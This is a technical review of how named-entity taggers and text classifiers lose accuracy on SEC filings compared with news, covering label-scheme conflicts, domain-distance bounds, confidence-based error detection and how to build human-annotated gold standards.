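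The 10-Ks in this test had 22 to 54 pages, and filings have grown since. Shah, Gullapalli and colleagues (2023), in *FiNER-ORD*, put the average 10-K at about 42,000 words in 2013 and at least 60,000 in 2022 and 2023. BERT-type taggers usually process one sentence or passage at a time. This avoids the copying, but if the first page defines "the Corporation", the tagger has no access to that definition when it processes page 90.

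10-Ks also contain many phrases that look like company names. Vilain and colleagues mention "AMD Athlon", a product whose name resembles a subsidiary's, and "Health Care", which can be the name of an operating division or an ordinary description of a market. Lawyers add more such phrases by capitalising any term that the document defines. Salinas Alvarado, Verspoor and Baldwin found in *Domain Adaption of Named Entity Recognition to Support Credit Risk Assessment* (2015) that a tagger trained on CoNLL-2003 marked "Credit Extensions" and "Repayment Period" as organisations in loan agreements filed with the SEC.

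### A BERT tagger on SEC filings

None of the taggers in the 2007 test had a pre-trained encoder. Au, Lampos and Cox (2022) tested one that did in *E-NER*. They collected 52 SEC filings from 2010. Paid crowd workers disagreed too much for their labels to be useful, so Au alone labelled the names in all 11,696 sentences. For their experiments, the researchers merged the seven classes of label, which include courts and legislation, into the four CoNLL-2003 types.

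The study compared four models. The simplest is a list of the names in the training data, which tags a phrase only if it is on the list. A hidden Markov model chooses the likeliest sequence of tags from how often words and tags occurred together in training. A conditional random field weighs hand-picked clues, such as capital letters, the first and last two letters of a word, and the same features of its neighbours. The fourth model is BERT. Each model was trained on CoNLL-2003 and tested on both news and filings, then trained and tested on filings. The table gives F1 scores in per cent.

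| Model | Trained on news, tested on news | Trained on news, tested on filings | Trained on filings, tested on filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name list | 59.6 | 13.6 | 49.1 |
| Hidden Markov model | 62.2 | 14.8 | 40.1 |
| Conditional random field | 82.0 | 21.6 | 90.2 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 61.1 | 96.1 |

Pre-training helps a great deal, since BERT kept two thirds of its score while the other models kept about a quarter. But BERT's 61.1% is still a poor result for a tagger that its developers would advertise at 90.5%.

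The paper's abstract reports drops of 29.4% to 60.4% "compared to training and testing on the E-NER collection", but those figures are actually the differences between the first two columns, the fall from the news test to the filings test. Compared with models trained on filings, the gap is 25.3 to 68.6 points, and 35.0 points for BERT. The first comparison is useful to someone who downloads a tagger and wants to know how far its real score will fall below the published one. The second keeps the test documents the same, so it shows how much training on the wrong kind of text lowers the score.

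The 96.1% may be too high a standard. Au and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, splitting the data into five parts and testing on each part after training on the other four. They do not state whether they kept each filing within one part. If they did not, the same company names probably occurred in both training and testing. Repeated names cannot explain the whole score, because the name list would then have done well too, and it reached only 49.1%.

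Sentences in these filings average 34.5 words, against 13.7 in the CoNLL-2003 training data, which is news text, and names average 2.68 tokens, against 1.45. Longer names leave more room for boundary mistakes. A tagger that got each token right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get 93% of average-length names right in news and 87% in filings.

Names are also much rarer in filings than in news. Au and colleagues' published counts work out to 11.5 names per 100 tokens in the CoNLL-2003 training data, which is news text, and 2.2 in the filings. A tagger that finds 90% of the names in either kind of text and produces one false name per 100 tokens would have a precision of 91% on news and 66% on filings. Its F1 would fall from 91% to 76%, even though it would make no more mistakes per page on filings than on news.

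The BERT model in the study was uncased, so it converted all text to lower case before processing it. This discards a strong clue to names in news, but it could help on filings, where capitals cannot mislead the model into tagging "Credit Extensions" as a company. The conditional random field does use capitals, and its score fell the most, from 82.0% to 21.6%. The study included no cased BERT, so its results cannot separate the benefit of pre-training from any benefit of ignoring capitals.

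The corpus also provides limited evidence about annual reports, because only two of its 52 documents are 10-Ks and one more is an amended 10-K. It covers 24 types of form, and quarterly reports, announcements of major events and fund prospectuses are more common.

### Names that the tagger has met before

A tagger can recognise a name because that name, or one like it, appeared in its training data, or because the context shows what kind of name it is. In "X abdicated the throne", for example, X must be a person whatever the name is. Relying on context would carry over better to filings, since a 10-K names many companies that no news story mentions.

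Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, measured how much taggers rely on a word itself and how much on the words around it. They trained models on CoNLL-2003 and restricted the information available to some of them. One restricted model was a table that gave each word its most frequent tag in the training data. Another used only the word's vector, so it could also recognise words similar to those in the training data. A third used only the surrounding words. They tested all the models on CoNLL-2003 news and Wikipedia articles. The scores are token-level F1 in per cent.

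| Information available to the model | CoNLL-2003 test | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Table of training words | 67.7 | 39.8 |
| The word's vector alone | 77.2 | 53.4 |
| The context alone | 59.8 | 30.2 |
| Word and context (recurrent network) | 91.0 | 63.6 |
| Word and context (BERT) | 92.5 | 75.2 |

On news, a plain table of words did better than a network that had learned from context alone, partly because 64.6% of the entity tokens in the CoNLL-2003 test data also occur in the training data. The figure is 41.6% for the Wikipedia articles, where every model except BERT lost at least 23 points.

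Models can learn contexts that are peculiar to one collection of documents. Nearly a third (32%) of the organisations in the CoNLL-2003 test data occur in sports results of the form "France 0 Italy 1", a pattern that a 10-K never contains. City names such as "Philadelphia" often refer to sports teams in CoNLL-2003 and so count as organisations. A tagger trained on this data could well mislabel a city in a filing's list of factories. MUC-6 has a different pattern, with 35% of the people in its test data following an honorific such as "Mr."

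Better use of context would help only in some cases. Agarwal and colleagues took 200 cases that the context-only network had got wrong, hid the word, and asked people to name its type. People got 47 right. In most of the others, they chose the wrong type because the hidden word conflicted with what the sentence suggested. A sentence in a 10-K about a little-known supplier may be no more informative.

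In *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) tested how badly unfamiliar names hurt a current tagger. The CoNLL-2003 test articles date almost entirely from three days in December 1996, so Liu and Ritter collected Reuters articles from the same three days in 2020 and labelled them in the style of the original. They then trained more than 20 models on the old training data and compared their scores on the two test sets.

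The F1 of an older recurrent network fell by 20% and that of BERT-large by 2%, while RoBERTa-large and a three-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 did not decline. The main cause was the age of the pre-training text. ELMo, an older system for producing word vectors, lost 5.7% when its pre-training text was news from 2007 to 2011 but only 1.4% when it was news from 2016 to 2019. Most models did at least as well on a fresh split of the 1990s data, so overuse of the old test set did not cause the declines.

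So a modern tagger does almost as well on new names in a familiar kind of text, provided that its encoder's pre-training text includes names from the period. Pre-training text drawn from web pages and news mentions the large listed companies many times, but probably not a holding company named in an exhibit. Liu and Ritter also deliberately kept the kind of text the same. BERT-large lost 2% on newer Reuters stories, but 17 points when Agarwal and colleagues trained it on Reuters and tested it on Wikipedia.

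Financial news is closer to the Reuters end of that range. Shah and colleagues labelled 201 financial news articles and compared RoBERTa-large models with different training data on 42 of them. The model trained on other articles from the same set scored 76.5%, and the one trained on CoNLL-2003 scored 69.5%. The gap was under 1 point for places and 11 points for organisations. The shift from general to financial news is therefore mild for a modern encoder, and it mostly affects company names.

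### Answer keys that follow different rules

Part of every loss reported so far may come from differences in annotation rules, a form of concept shift, because different annotators labeled the Wikipedia, E-NER and financial news collections.

In *Beyond Boundaries*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a BERT tagger on CoNLL-2003 and scored its locations against those in OntoNotes. The F1 score was 8.7%, and it was 2.4% in the opposite direction. The scores are this low almost entirely because the two datasets define "location" differently. CoNLL-2003 includes countries, states and cities, as well as things like mountain ranges and bodies of water. OntoNotes has a separate geo-political type for countries, states and cities, as with "Ohio" in the Marlow Tools sentence.

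The tagger trained on CoNLL-2003 found 65% of the OntoNotes locations, but its precision was 4.6% because it also marked every country and city as a location. The tagger trained on OntoNotes had a precision of 64.5% but found only 1.2% of the CoNLL-2003 locations, because it tagged nearly all the others as geo-political. A user could fix the first case by renaming a tag in the answer key.

Yang and colleagues compared 54 English and Chinese datasets and sorted the conflicts in their labelling into four kinds. Two datasets may use the same label, such as "location", for different ranges of things. They may mark the start or end of a name in different places. One may count a pronoun or a description such as "a hunter" as a mention of a person, while the other does not. Or one may have both a general type such as "person" and a narrower one such as "writer", so that annotators use the general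 type only for entities the narrower one doesn't cover.

Even people using the same labelling scheme can disagree about the correct label. When Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala checked OntoNotes, they needed a separate category for labels they could not judge correct or incorrect. Several teams have published corrected versions of the CoNLL-2003 test data that disagree with one another. *CoNLL#* (2024) arbitrates between them and concludes that no single reading of the rules is infallible and that hard cases are often a matter of judgement.

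The annotators of the SEC loan agreements mentioned above had a program label every "lender" and "borrower" as a person. Shah and colleagues found that these two words make up 90% of the person tokens in the training portion and 46% of all its entity tokens. RoBERTa-large, trained on these agreements and tested on financial news, scored 17.3% overall and 4.1% on organisations. The same labels probably also contributed to the drop reported in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), where a BERT tagger trained on the agreements scored 70.3% on filings but 38.3% on financial news.

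### How much of the loss is real error

The strongest case for blaming the annotation rules comes from German. In *NER-D*, Brinner, Cimiano and colleagues (2026) assembled 13 datasets from nine domains, including law, medicine, finance, agriculture and archaeology. They gave four language models a short description of each dataset's entity types and asked for the names. The models did no better on Wikipedia and political texts than on archaeology and agriculture, but their scores could differ widely within one domain. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored 56% on one medical dataset and 28% on another. The researchers conclude that the label set and the annotation procedure matter more than the domain.

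Their scores also show roughly how much of the error comes from disagreements about boundaries. They computed F1 once with exact matching and once with near matches allowed, so that an extra "the", for example, would not count as an error. Without examples or further training, the models averaged 43% to 51% on exact matches and 61% to 66% on near matches. So 14 to 18 points of the error came from names that the models had found and classified correctly, but with slightly different wording or boundaries. After fine-tuning on each dataset, the gap shrank to about 7 points, which suggests that the models had learned each dataset's labeling conventions. Of the 13 datasets, the closest to company filings is a set of fund prospectuses. It shows the same pattern, with 61% to 65% on exact matches and 77% to 84% on near ones.

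This evidence applies only partly to a downloaded tagger. The four models were general-purpose and followed a written instruction, so they had not been trained to follow news conventions or rely on sports results. Domain and label set also change together across the datasets, and 13 datasets are too few to separate their effects. The results support only the claim that specialist vocabulary alone does not cause a model with broad pre-training to fail.

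In the 2007 test, however, Vilain and colleagues scored MUC-style taggers under MUC-6 rules, converted the output to match, and gave partial credit for boundaries. These steps removed most of the conflicts between annotation schemes, and making "the Corporation" optional removed another. The four untuned taggers still scored 26 to 28 points lower than they had on general news, so most of their loss was real rather than a result of differing annotation schemes. These taggers were not pre-trained, though.

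For BERT on SEC filings, nobody has separated the effect of the change in text from the effect of differences in labeling. Au and colleagues merged their classes to fit CoNLL-2003, but one person decided what counted as a name and where it ended, and the team reports no scores by entity type or scores that accept near matches. The 29-point fall in BERT's score is therefore an upper limit on the effect of the change in text alone.

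For somebody reading a tagger's output on a 10-K, the mistakes divide roughly as follows.

| Output on a filing | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| "Ohio" as a location, where the key has a geo-political entity | Only the name of the type differs |
| "the White House", where the key leaves out "the" | The boundary rules differ |
| No tag on "the Corporation" | An error only if the user wants every mention of the company |
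| "AMD Athlon" as an organisation | An error under any of these schemes |
| "Repayment Period" as an organisation | An error under any of these schemes |
| No tag on a subsidiary's full name | An error under any of these schemes |

The third row matters especially in annual reports. Shah and colleagues chose news over 10-Ks for their dataset partly because the filing company's own name dominates the organisation mentions in a 10-K. The rule on "the Company" and "the Corporation" can therefore apply to a large share of all mentions. Two people who apply different rules can then get very different F1 scores for the same tagger on the same filing, while the subsidiaries and customers it missed barely affect either score.

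## Can the failure be detected without labelled documents?

Someone who downloads a classifier to run on annual reports usually has thousands of unlabelled filings and no labelled ones. Labelling even a few hundred sentences takes skilled people and written rules, so a warning computed from the unlabelled text would save a good deal of money. Researchers have tried two kinds of signal. One measures how much the new documents differ from the classifier's training text, and the other uses the classifier's confidence in its own labels. Both can detect large changes in the text, but neither gives a dependable error rate or detects a change in the correct labels when the text stays the same.

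### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error of a two-class classifier $h$ in a new domain:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(S,T) + \lambda$$

Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the classifier's error rate on source text and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is its error rate on target text. The divergence $d(S,T)$ is defined over all the classifiers that the training algorithm could have produced, for example all linear classifiers that use the same word counts. Any two of them disagree on some share of the source texts and some share of the target texts, and $d(S,T)$ is twice the largest gap between those two shares for any pair. It can be estimated from unlabelled text because the calculation doesn't use correct labels. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source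 and target error that any one of these classifiers achieves.

Let $h^*$ be that best joint classifier. On target text, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of $d$, they disagree on target text at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ more often than on source text. Wherever they disagree on source text, one of them must be wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding these up gives the bound.

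Nobody can compute $\lambda$ without target labels, because it includes the error of $h^*$ on the target. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labels to estimate it would not need a source classifier. In their experiments on Amazon reviews of different products, they treated $\lambda$ as negligible. That is reasonable when the same words express praise for books and for kitchenware, but much less reasonable between film reviews and filings. Suppose that 10% of the sentences in each domain have wordings that occur in both domains but deserve opposite labels, such as "The outcome is unpredictable". Whatever label a classifier gives such a sentence, it is wrong in one of the domains, so $\lambda$ is at least 0.10 however similar the two collections look.

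The bound is also far too loose to serve as an estimate. The full version adds an allowance for measuring $d$ on a finite sample. For the linear classifiers in the Amazon experiments, which used 1,600 word and word-pair counts, that allowance is almost 10 with 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each domain, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. Ben-David and colleagues left the allowance out and checked only whether the remaining terms moved in the same direction as the measured error. The two did move together, and classifiers trained on kinds of review more distant from clothing made more mistakes on clothing reviews.

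### Measuring the distance between two collections

Computing $d$ exactly is not feasible. In 2006, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, had already described a substitute that takes an afternoon to compute. Mix equal numbers of texts from the two collections, train a classifier to tell which collection each text came from, and measure its error rate $e$. The proxy A-distance is then

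$$2(1 - 2e)$$

If the classifier does no better than guessing, $e$ is 0.5 and the distance is 0. If it never makes a mistake, the distance is 2. *What Transfers Under Source Shift?* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 81.2% for two collections of climate disclosures, which means an error of 0.188 and a distance of about 1.25. The two collections need to supply equal numbers of texts. If 70% came from one collection, a program that always guessed that collection would be 70% accurate, and the formula would give a distance of 0.8 even though the program had not learned to tell the collections apart.

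The distance between film reviews and 10-Ks is presumably close to 2, since a word like "registrant" readily identifies a filing. Half of 2 is 1, so at that distance the bound allows any error rate up to 100%. The distance also stops rising once two collections can be separated perfectly, so it could not show whether loan agreements or risk factors are further from film reviews.

Maximum mean discrepancy has no such ceiling. An encoder first turns every text into a vector. The discrepancy is the largest difference in average value between the two collections that any function from a chosen family can produce. With linear functions, the simplest choice, it is the distance between the average vectors of the two collections. Its scale depends on the encoder, so a value of 13 can be interpreted only by comparison with other values from the same encoder. The linear version also cannot detect differences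 that leave the averages equal, such as one collection being more varied than the other.

The distance between two domains can be small even when a classifier's error is very high, whichever distance measure is used. Ben-David and colleagues showed this in a 2006 paper with a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. They trained it on 100 sentences from the Wall Street Journal and applied it to biomedical abstracts, using three numerical representations of the same text.

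| Representation of the text | Proxy A-distance | Training loss on news | Error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 1.796 | 0.003 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.223 | 0.254 | 56.1% |
| Projection learned from both domains | 0.211 | 0.070 | 21.6% |

The random projection reduced about three million features to 200. This made news and medicine harder to tell apart, but it also made nouns and verbs harder to tell apart, which is why the training loss is high. The distance is informative only alongside the source error, as the bound implies. This also applies to adversarial alignment, which lowers the distance by design because it trains an encoder to make the two domains hard to tell apart.

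### How well distance predicts the loss

Elsahar and Gallé (2019) report the most favourable results in *To Annotate or Not?*, where they tried to predict how many percentage points of accuracy a classifier would lose in a new domain. They trained a sentiment classifier on each of 23 kinds of English review (21 Amazon product categories, Yelp, and IMDB film reviews) and tested it on the others, which gave 506 domain shifts. For each new domain, they fitted a straight line relating a warning signal to the accuracy loss measured in other domains, then used the line to predict the loss in the new one.

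They used several signals. Two were versions of the proxy A-distance, one computed from the text and the other from the vectors inside the sentiment classifier. (They omit the leading 2 from the formula, so their distances run from 0 to 1.) A third was the drop in the classifier's average confidence from source to target. For a fourth, the reverse test, they labelled the target text with the classifier, trained a new classifier on those labels, and measured how much worse the new one did on source text.

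In a second round, they put one tag at the start of every source review and a different tag at the start of every target review, to create an irrelevant difference between the domains. The table gives the average error of the predicted loss, in percentage points.

| Signal | Ordinary reviews | Reviews with tags |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict the average loss | 5.20 | 4.35 |
| Distance, from the text | 2.51 | 4.35 |
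| Distance, from the classifier's vectors | 2.15 | 4.60 |
| Reverse test | 2.88 | 3.63 |
| Fall in confidence, after recalibration | 2.67 | 2.81 |

On ordinary reviews, every signal roughly halved the error. With the tags, the distances became useless, because the domain classifier could tell the domains apart from the first word alone. Deeper networks were less affected, probably because their upper layers discarded the tags. Filings contain many similar markers, such as item numbers, the phrase "the Company" and references to forms and exhibits. These all distinguish a 10-K from a news story, but most have nothing to do with whether a sentence is good or bad news.

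The method also needs labelled documents from domains other than the target. Elsahar and Gallé found that three labelled domains gave an acceptable error, but all their domains were customer reviews labelled by star rating. Applying the method to a move from reviews to 10-Ks would mean extrapolating well beyond the data used to fit it.

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, tested distance on a larger scale, with 21 models, seven tasks and more than 14,000 domain shifts. They distinguish two kinds of loss. The source drop is the fall from a model's score on source text to its score on target text, and the target drop is how far it scores on target text below a model trained on target text. Au and colleagues' BERT tagger had a source drop of 29.4 points and a target drop of 35.0 points on SEC filings. The two drops differ when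 models trained and tested on the same kind of text score higher on one kind than on the other.

To measure the distance between domains, Calderon and colleagues compared how often the 10,000 most common words occur in each, using Jensen-Shannon divergence. The correlations below are rank correlations, averaged over the fine-tuned models.

| Task | Average loss (points) | Correlation of distance with source drop | Correlation of distance with target drop |
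|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 3.5 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Sentiment towards particular features of a product | 23.0 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 2.7 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Question answering | 0.6 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

Distance works where the loss is large, and it works for sentiment in particular. The user of a downloaded classifier cares about the source drop, however, and there the correlation for review sentiment is only 0.43. The source drop depends heavily on how hard the target text is for any model. In the five tasks other than the two sentiment ones, the difference in difficulty between source and target had a rank correlation of 0.86 or more with the source drop. Measuring that difficulty takes labelled target text. (For large language models that see a few labelled examples in the prompt, the correlation with distance was close to zero for sentiment,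 but these models also lost much less.)

Predicting failure from distance is harder for entity taggers, because much of their success depends on particular names. In *Konooz*, Jarrar, Hamad and Khalilia (2025) built a collection of 777,000 tokens covering 16 varieties of Arabic in ten subject areas, and had annotators mark 21 types of entity. Four existing Arabic taggers scored 26 to 34 points lower on this collection than on their own test data when averaged over the varieties, and 29 to 38 points lower when averaged over subject areas. (The paper gives 25 to 30 for the varieties, but one of its averages does not match the scores it lists.) They then computed maximum mean discrepancies with vectors from an Arabic BERT model.

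Scores broadly fell as the text moved further from the training data. The best tagger, trained mostly on formal Modern Standard Arabic, scored 92% on its own data, 73% on the formal Arabic in the new collection, the variety closest to its training text, and 64% on average over all varieties. But the distances were a poor guide to scores on individual varieties. Iraqi text lay furthest from formal Arabic, at a discrepancy of 36, yet the tagger scored 67% on it, above its average. Jarrar and colleagues checked the cases by hand and found more than 700 phrases relating to Iraq in the training data. A tagger trained on another set did best on Lebanese text, which the researchers attribute to the 2,099 mentions of Lebanese names in its training data. The distances can miss this kind of overlap because sentence vectors average over all the words in a sentence, most of which are not names.

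For filings, this suggests measuring the share of company names in the target text that also occur in the tagger's training data, which is a more specific check than overall distance. But listing the names in the target text is the tagger's job, so a user can run this check only on names already known from another source, such as a list of subsidiaries.

Distance measures also assume that the user knows where one domain ends and another begins. In *Named Entity Recognition in a Very Homogeneous Domain*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2023) sorted sentences from a single newspaper, the New York Times, by the news desk that produced them. They trained a separate BERT tagger on each of the nine desks and tested each tagger on all nine. The average F1 was 94.9% when the training and test sentences came from the same desk and 86.4% when they came from different desks. The worst pairing, training on classified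 notices and testing on foreign news, scored 64.2%. Classified notices have an odd layout, with sentences that begin "WEISER–Joel, passed away", and sports stories contain names that could belong to a person or a team.

The sections of a 10-K differ from each other at least as much as the desks of a newspaper do. A single distance for the whole filing would average over the business description, the risk factors and the notes to the accounts, and could look moderate even if one section was too different for the tagger to handle. Section headings help separate these parts, as the desk labels did at the newspaper. Agarwal and Nenkova tried to recover the desks from the text alone, using automatic clustering and a general-purpose classifier, and the best attempt got 30% right.

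### What a classifier's confidence reveals

A classifier's confidence in a label is the highest of its softmax probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90 of every 100 labels with a confidence of 0.9 are right. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions.

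Neural networks are often overconfident, and a common fix is temperature scaling, which divides the scores $z_k$ by a constant $T$ before applying the softmax. With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, the confidence is 0.88, but with $T = 2$ it is 0.73. Developers choose $T$ to correct overconfidence on labelled source text, so the same value may not suit a 10-K.

Calibration is a property of the whole set of predictions, but to decide which individual labels to trust, a user needs the wrong ones to have lower confidence than the right ones. Error-detection AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If it is high, the user can apply selective prediction, in which the classifier labels only the items on which it is most confident and passes the rest to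 a person. The share it labels is called coverage, and the error rate on that share is called risk.

A classifier can be well calibrated even if its confidence scores don't separate its correct predictions from its errors. For example, one that is right 60% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.5.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to estimate a classifier's accuracy from its confidence without calibrated probabilities. The method sets a confidence threshold on source data and applies it to target data. For example, the DistilBERT classifier that Hugging Face publishes gets 794 of 872 film-review sentences right, or 91%. The user finds the confidence that 91% of those sentences exceed, say 0.80, then runs the classifier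 on 1,000 sentences from filings. If 640 of them exceed 0.80, the estimated accuracy is 64%. (The 0.80 and the 640 are invented.) In tests on image and language benchmarks, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

The method would fail on a 10-K with this classifier. It treats every sentence above the threshold as correctly labelled, but the classifier has no neutral class, so it mislabels every neutral sentence in a filing. The estimate is right only if all of those sentences fall below the threshold, and the neutral sentence about a film made in France, which scored 0.89, would be above it. Elsahar and Gallé found that confidence held up well on tagging, where the distance measures failed, but their results do not cover this situation because their source and target reviews all had the same two classes.

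### Confidence in a tagger trained on filings

Zheng and colleagues' 2026 study of taggers trained on SEC loan agreements provides the fullest evidence on model confidence in financial text. They fine-tuned BERT and two small Qwen language models on 1,014 sentences, then tested them on other loan agreements, financial news, and tweets about general topics. They set any thresholds and temperatures on loan agreements and kept them fixed, as a user without target labels would have to.

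For BERT, the confidence of a name is the highest softmax probability for each of its words, averaged over the words. Qwen writes out a list of names, so its confidence can be measured in other ways. Zheng and colleagues compared the probability of the whole written answer, the probability of just the words in the name, and the share of five separately sampled answers that contained the name. The table shows the results for BERT and the smaller Qwen model, averaged over three training runs.

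| | Loan agreements | Financial news | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: F1 | 70.3% | 38.3% | 24.1% |
| BERT: recall | 74.2% | 37.6% | 18.4% |
| BERT: error-detection AUROC | 0.922 | 0.633 | 0.615 |
| BERT: calibration error | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Qwen: F1 | 37.4% | 22.6% | 26.7% |
| Qwen: AUROC, whole answer | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 |
| Qwen: AUROC, words of the name | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 |
| Qwen: AUROC, share of sampled answers | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.682 |

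BERT's confidence separated correct names from incorrect ones not much better than chance on most documents, but very well on loan agreements. There, keeping the more confident half of its names raised precision from 66.7% to 98.7%. Part of that success is probably due to the data, because person names make up two thirds of the names in the test set, and most "persons" in this corpus are the words "lender" and "borrower", which a tagger can memorize.

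BERT's calibration error did not grow under the shift. The gap between average confidence and precision cannot exceed the calibration error, so averaging BERT's confidence over the news sentences would have estimated its precision of 39% to within about 7 points. A user would have learned that most of the names it marked were wrong, but not which ones. Zheng and colleagues warn that calibration estimates from so few sentences can be unstable, so this result suggests that the approach could work but does not establish it.

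A tagger also gives confidence scores only to the names it marks. BERT missed 62% of the names in financial news, so those names had no scores to inspect. An analyst who checks only the low-confidence names in a 10-K would not find the subsidiaries that the tagger missed.

The abstention results are for the smaller Qwen model. A sentence's confidence was that of its least certain name, or the probability of the whole answer if the output contained no names. On loan agreements, the model made at least one mistake in 34.3% of sentences, but in fewer than 2% of sentences among the 40% with the highest confidence. On financial news, the error rate fell from 58.8% to between 15% and 25%, and only when the model answered a small share of the sentences. On tweets, the model made mistakes in about 95% of sentences, and none of the confidence measures identified a group of sentences reliable enough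 to keep.

The error rate of under 2% on the most confident 40% of sentences is weaker evidence than it appears. The loan-agreement test set has 299 sentences, so that 40% is about 120 sentences, with two mistakes or fewer. With two mistakes in 120, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. The model also gets a sentence without names right simply by listing none. Such sentences probably lower the error rate, though the study does not report them separately.

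The three measures for Qwen failed in different ways. The probability of the whole answer was the best guide on loan agreements and the worst on tweets. Most of the answer is fixed formatting, which the model gives a probability near 1 whatever the input, and this hides its uncertainty about the name. The share of sampled answers containing the name was the best calibrated, with an error of 0.10 to 0.12 against 0.36 to 0.41 for the probability of the name's words. But under both shifts, names that appeared in all five answers were correct less often than that agreement suggested. Zheng and colleagues found that on tweets the model tagged prominent capitalised words as people or organisations every time. In filings, the model would probably make the same mistake with "Repayment Period".

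The larger Qwen model, which was trained only once, did better on news (52.1%) and tweets (47.7%) than on the loan agreements it had trained on (46.2%). Its confidence scores were still less reliable on tweets, where its AUROC was 0.64 to 0.66 on all the measures. Confidence scores can therefore become less reliable even where accuracy does not fall.

All these shifts are from filings to other text, whereas the user of a ready-made tagger faces the opposite shift, from news to filings. The loss may differ between the two directions, because news has many more kinds of sentence than a loan agreement and a tagger trained on it may handle the shift better. The two other test sets have only 300 sentences each. They also differ from the loan agreements in topic, date, annotation rules and style, so the study does not show which of these differences caused the collapse in AUROC.

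Zheng and colleagues propose, but did not build, a system that combines the two kinds of signal. A distance check would first reject documents too unlike the training text, confidence would then sort the rest, and people would handle whatever remained. Elsahar and Gallé combined all their signals in one regression, which predicted the loss slightly less well than the best single signal (an error of 2.22 points against 2.15 on ordinary reviews). However, their test was to predict an average, which is harder than only rejecting tweets.

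### Why neither signal reveals concept shift

Garg and colleagues proved that no method can always estimate accuracy from labelled source text and unlabelled target text. An estimate is possible only if an assumption about the shift determines $p_T(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given a target text. They illustrate this with two overlapping bell curves.

Suppose a classifier labels a sentence positive if it contains the word "growth" and negative otherwise. In the source text, half the sentences are positive, and the word occurs in 90% of the positive ones and 30% of the negative ones, so the classifier is right 80% of the time. Of the sentences with the word, 75% are positive, and of those without it, 87.5% are negative. In the target text, the word occurs in 36% of sentences, which can be counted without labels. Here is the classifier's accuracy on that text under three assumptions.

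| Assumption about the target | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Covariate shift: 75% of sentences with the word are still positive, and 87.5% of those without it are still negative | 83% |
| Label shift: only 10% of sentences are positive, and the word is as common as before within each class | 72% |
| Concept shift: annotators now call only 25% of sentences with the word positive, and nothing changes for those without it | 65% |

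The unlabelled text and the classifier's outputs are identical in all three rows, so every distance and confidence score computed from them is identical too. Any method that relies on them must therefore give the same estimate for each row, and that estimate can be right in at most one. The average confidence of a classifier calibrated on the source text would be 83%, which is correct only if $p(y \mid x)$ has not changed.

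More unlabelled filings or a better encoder cannot solve this problem, which is also common in practice. If one group labels filings by the author's feelings and another labels the same filings as an investor would, the proxy A-distance between their datasets is zero. Similarly, an entity tagger trained on CoNLL-2003 can label Ohio a location with full confidence when it is labelled a geo-political entity in an OntoNotes answer key.

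This also limits what the favourable results for distance can show. Elsahar and Gallé derived every sentiment label from star ratings, and Calderon and colleagues left out pairs of datasets with different annotation guidelines to study changes of topic alone. Their correlations therefore describe shifts in which the labelling rule stays the same. The rule does change between film reviews and annual reports, and the only way to find out how much that matters is to label some of the reports under the rule the user cares about.

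## How is a classifier validated against human annotation?

Validating a classifier means scoring its output against a gold standard, which is a sample of target documents that people have labelled under written rules. The researcher first defines the labels in a codebook, then draws a sample from the documents under study. Several trained people label the sample without seeing one another's answers. The researcher then measures how closely they agree, settles their disputes, and scores the tool once, on labels that nobody used to choose or adjust it. Several published studies of company filings left out one of these steps, which changes what their scores mean.

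### Writing the codebook

A codebook defines each label and gives rules and examples for hard cases. For sentiment in a 10-K, it has to specify whether the label records the writer's view or an investor's, and how to label a sentence that states an accounting policy. For named entities, it has to specify whether "the Company" counts and whether "Inc." is part of the name.

The questions put to annotators can be quite narrow. For *What's the Tone?* (Boukes, van de Velde and colleagues, 2020), 22 student assistants labelled Dutch economic news from February to July 2015. They judged tone with regard to the economy, not how positive an article sounded in general. They rated each headline before reading the article, so that the text could not influence them. For the whole article, they judged whether it described the current state of the Dutch economy as good or bad, with "unemployment is too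 high" as an example of bad. There was a separate answer for articles that made no such judgement, which probably would have included a cheerful story about one company's profits.

Draft rules need testing on real documents. For *A Domain-Specific Curated Benchmark for Entity and Document-Level Relation Extraction*, Martinelli, Marchesin and colleagues (2026) had experts mark names and the relations between them in medical abstracts about gut bacteria and the brain. The experts drafted their scheme from 100 abstracts, then labelled some together in training sessions and revised the rules during the process. They changed the rules again after the first round of labelling and corrected the documents they had already finished. Otherwise, the dataset would have contained labels based on two different sets of rules.

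### Drawing the sample

The sample has to come from the documents the researcher will analyse. If the study covers the risk factors of small companies from 2005 to 2024, a sample of recent filings by large companies tests the tool on a different domain.

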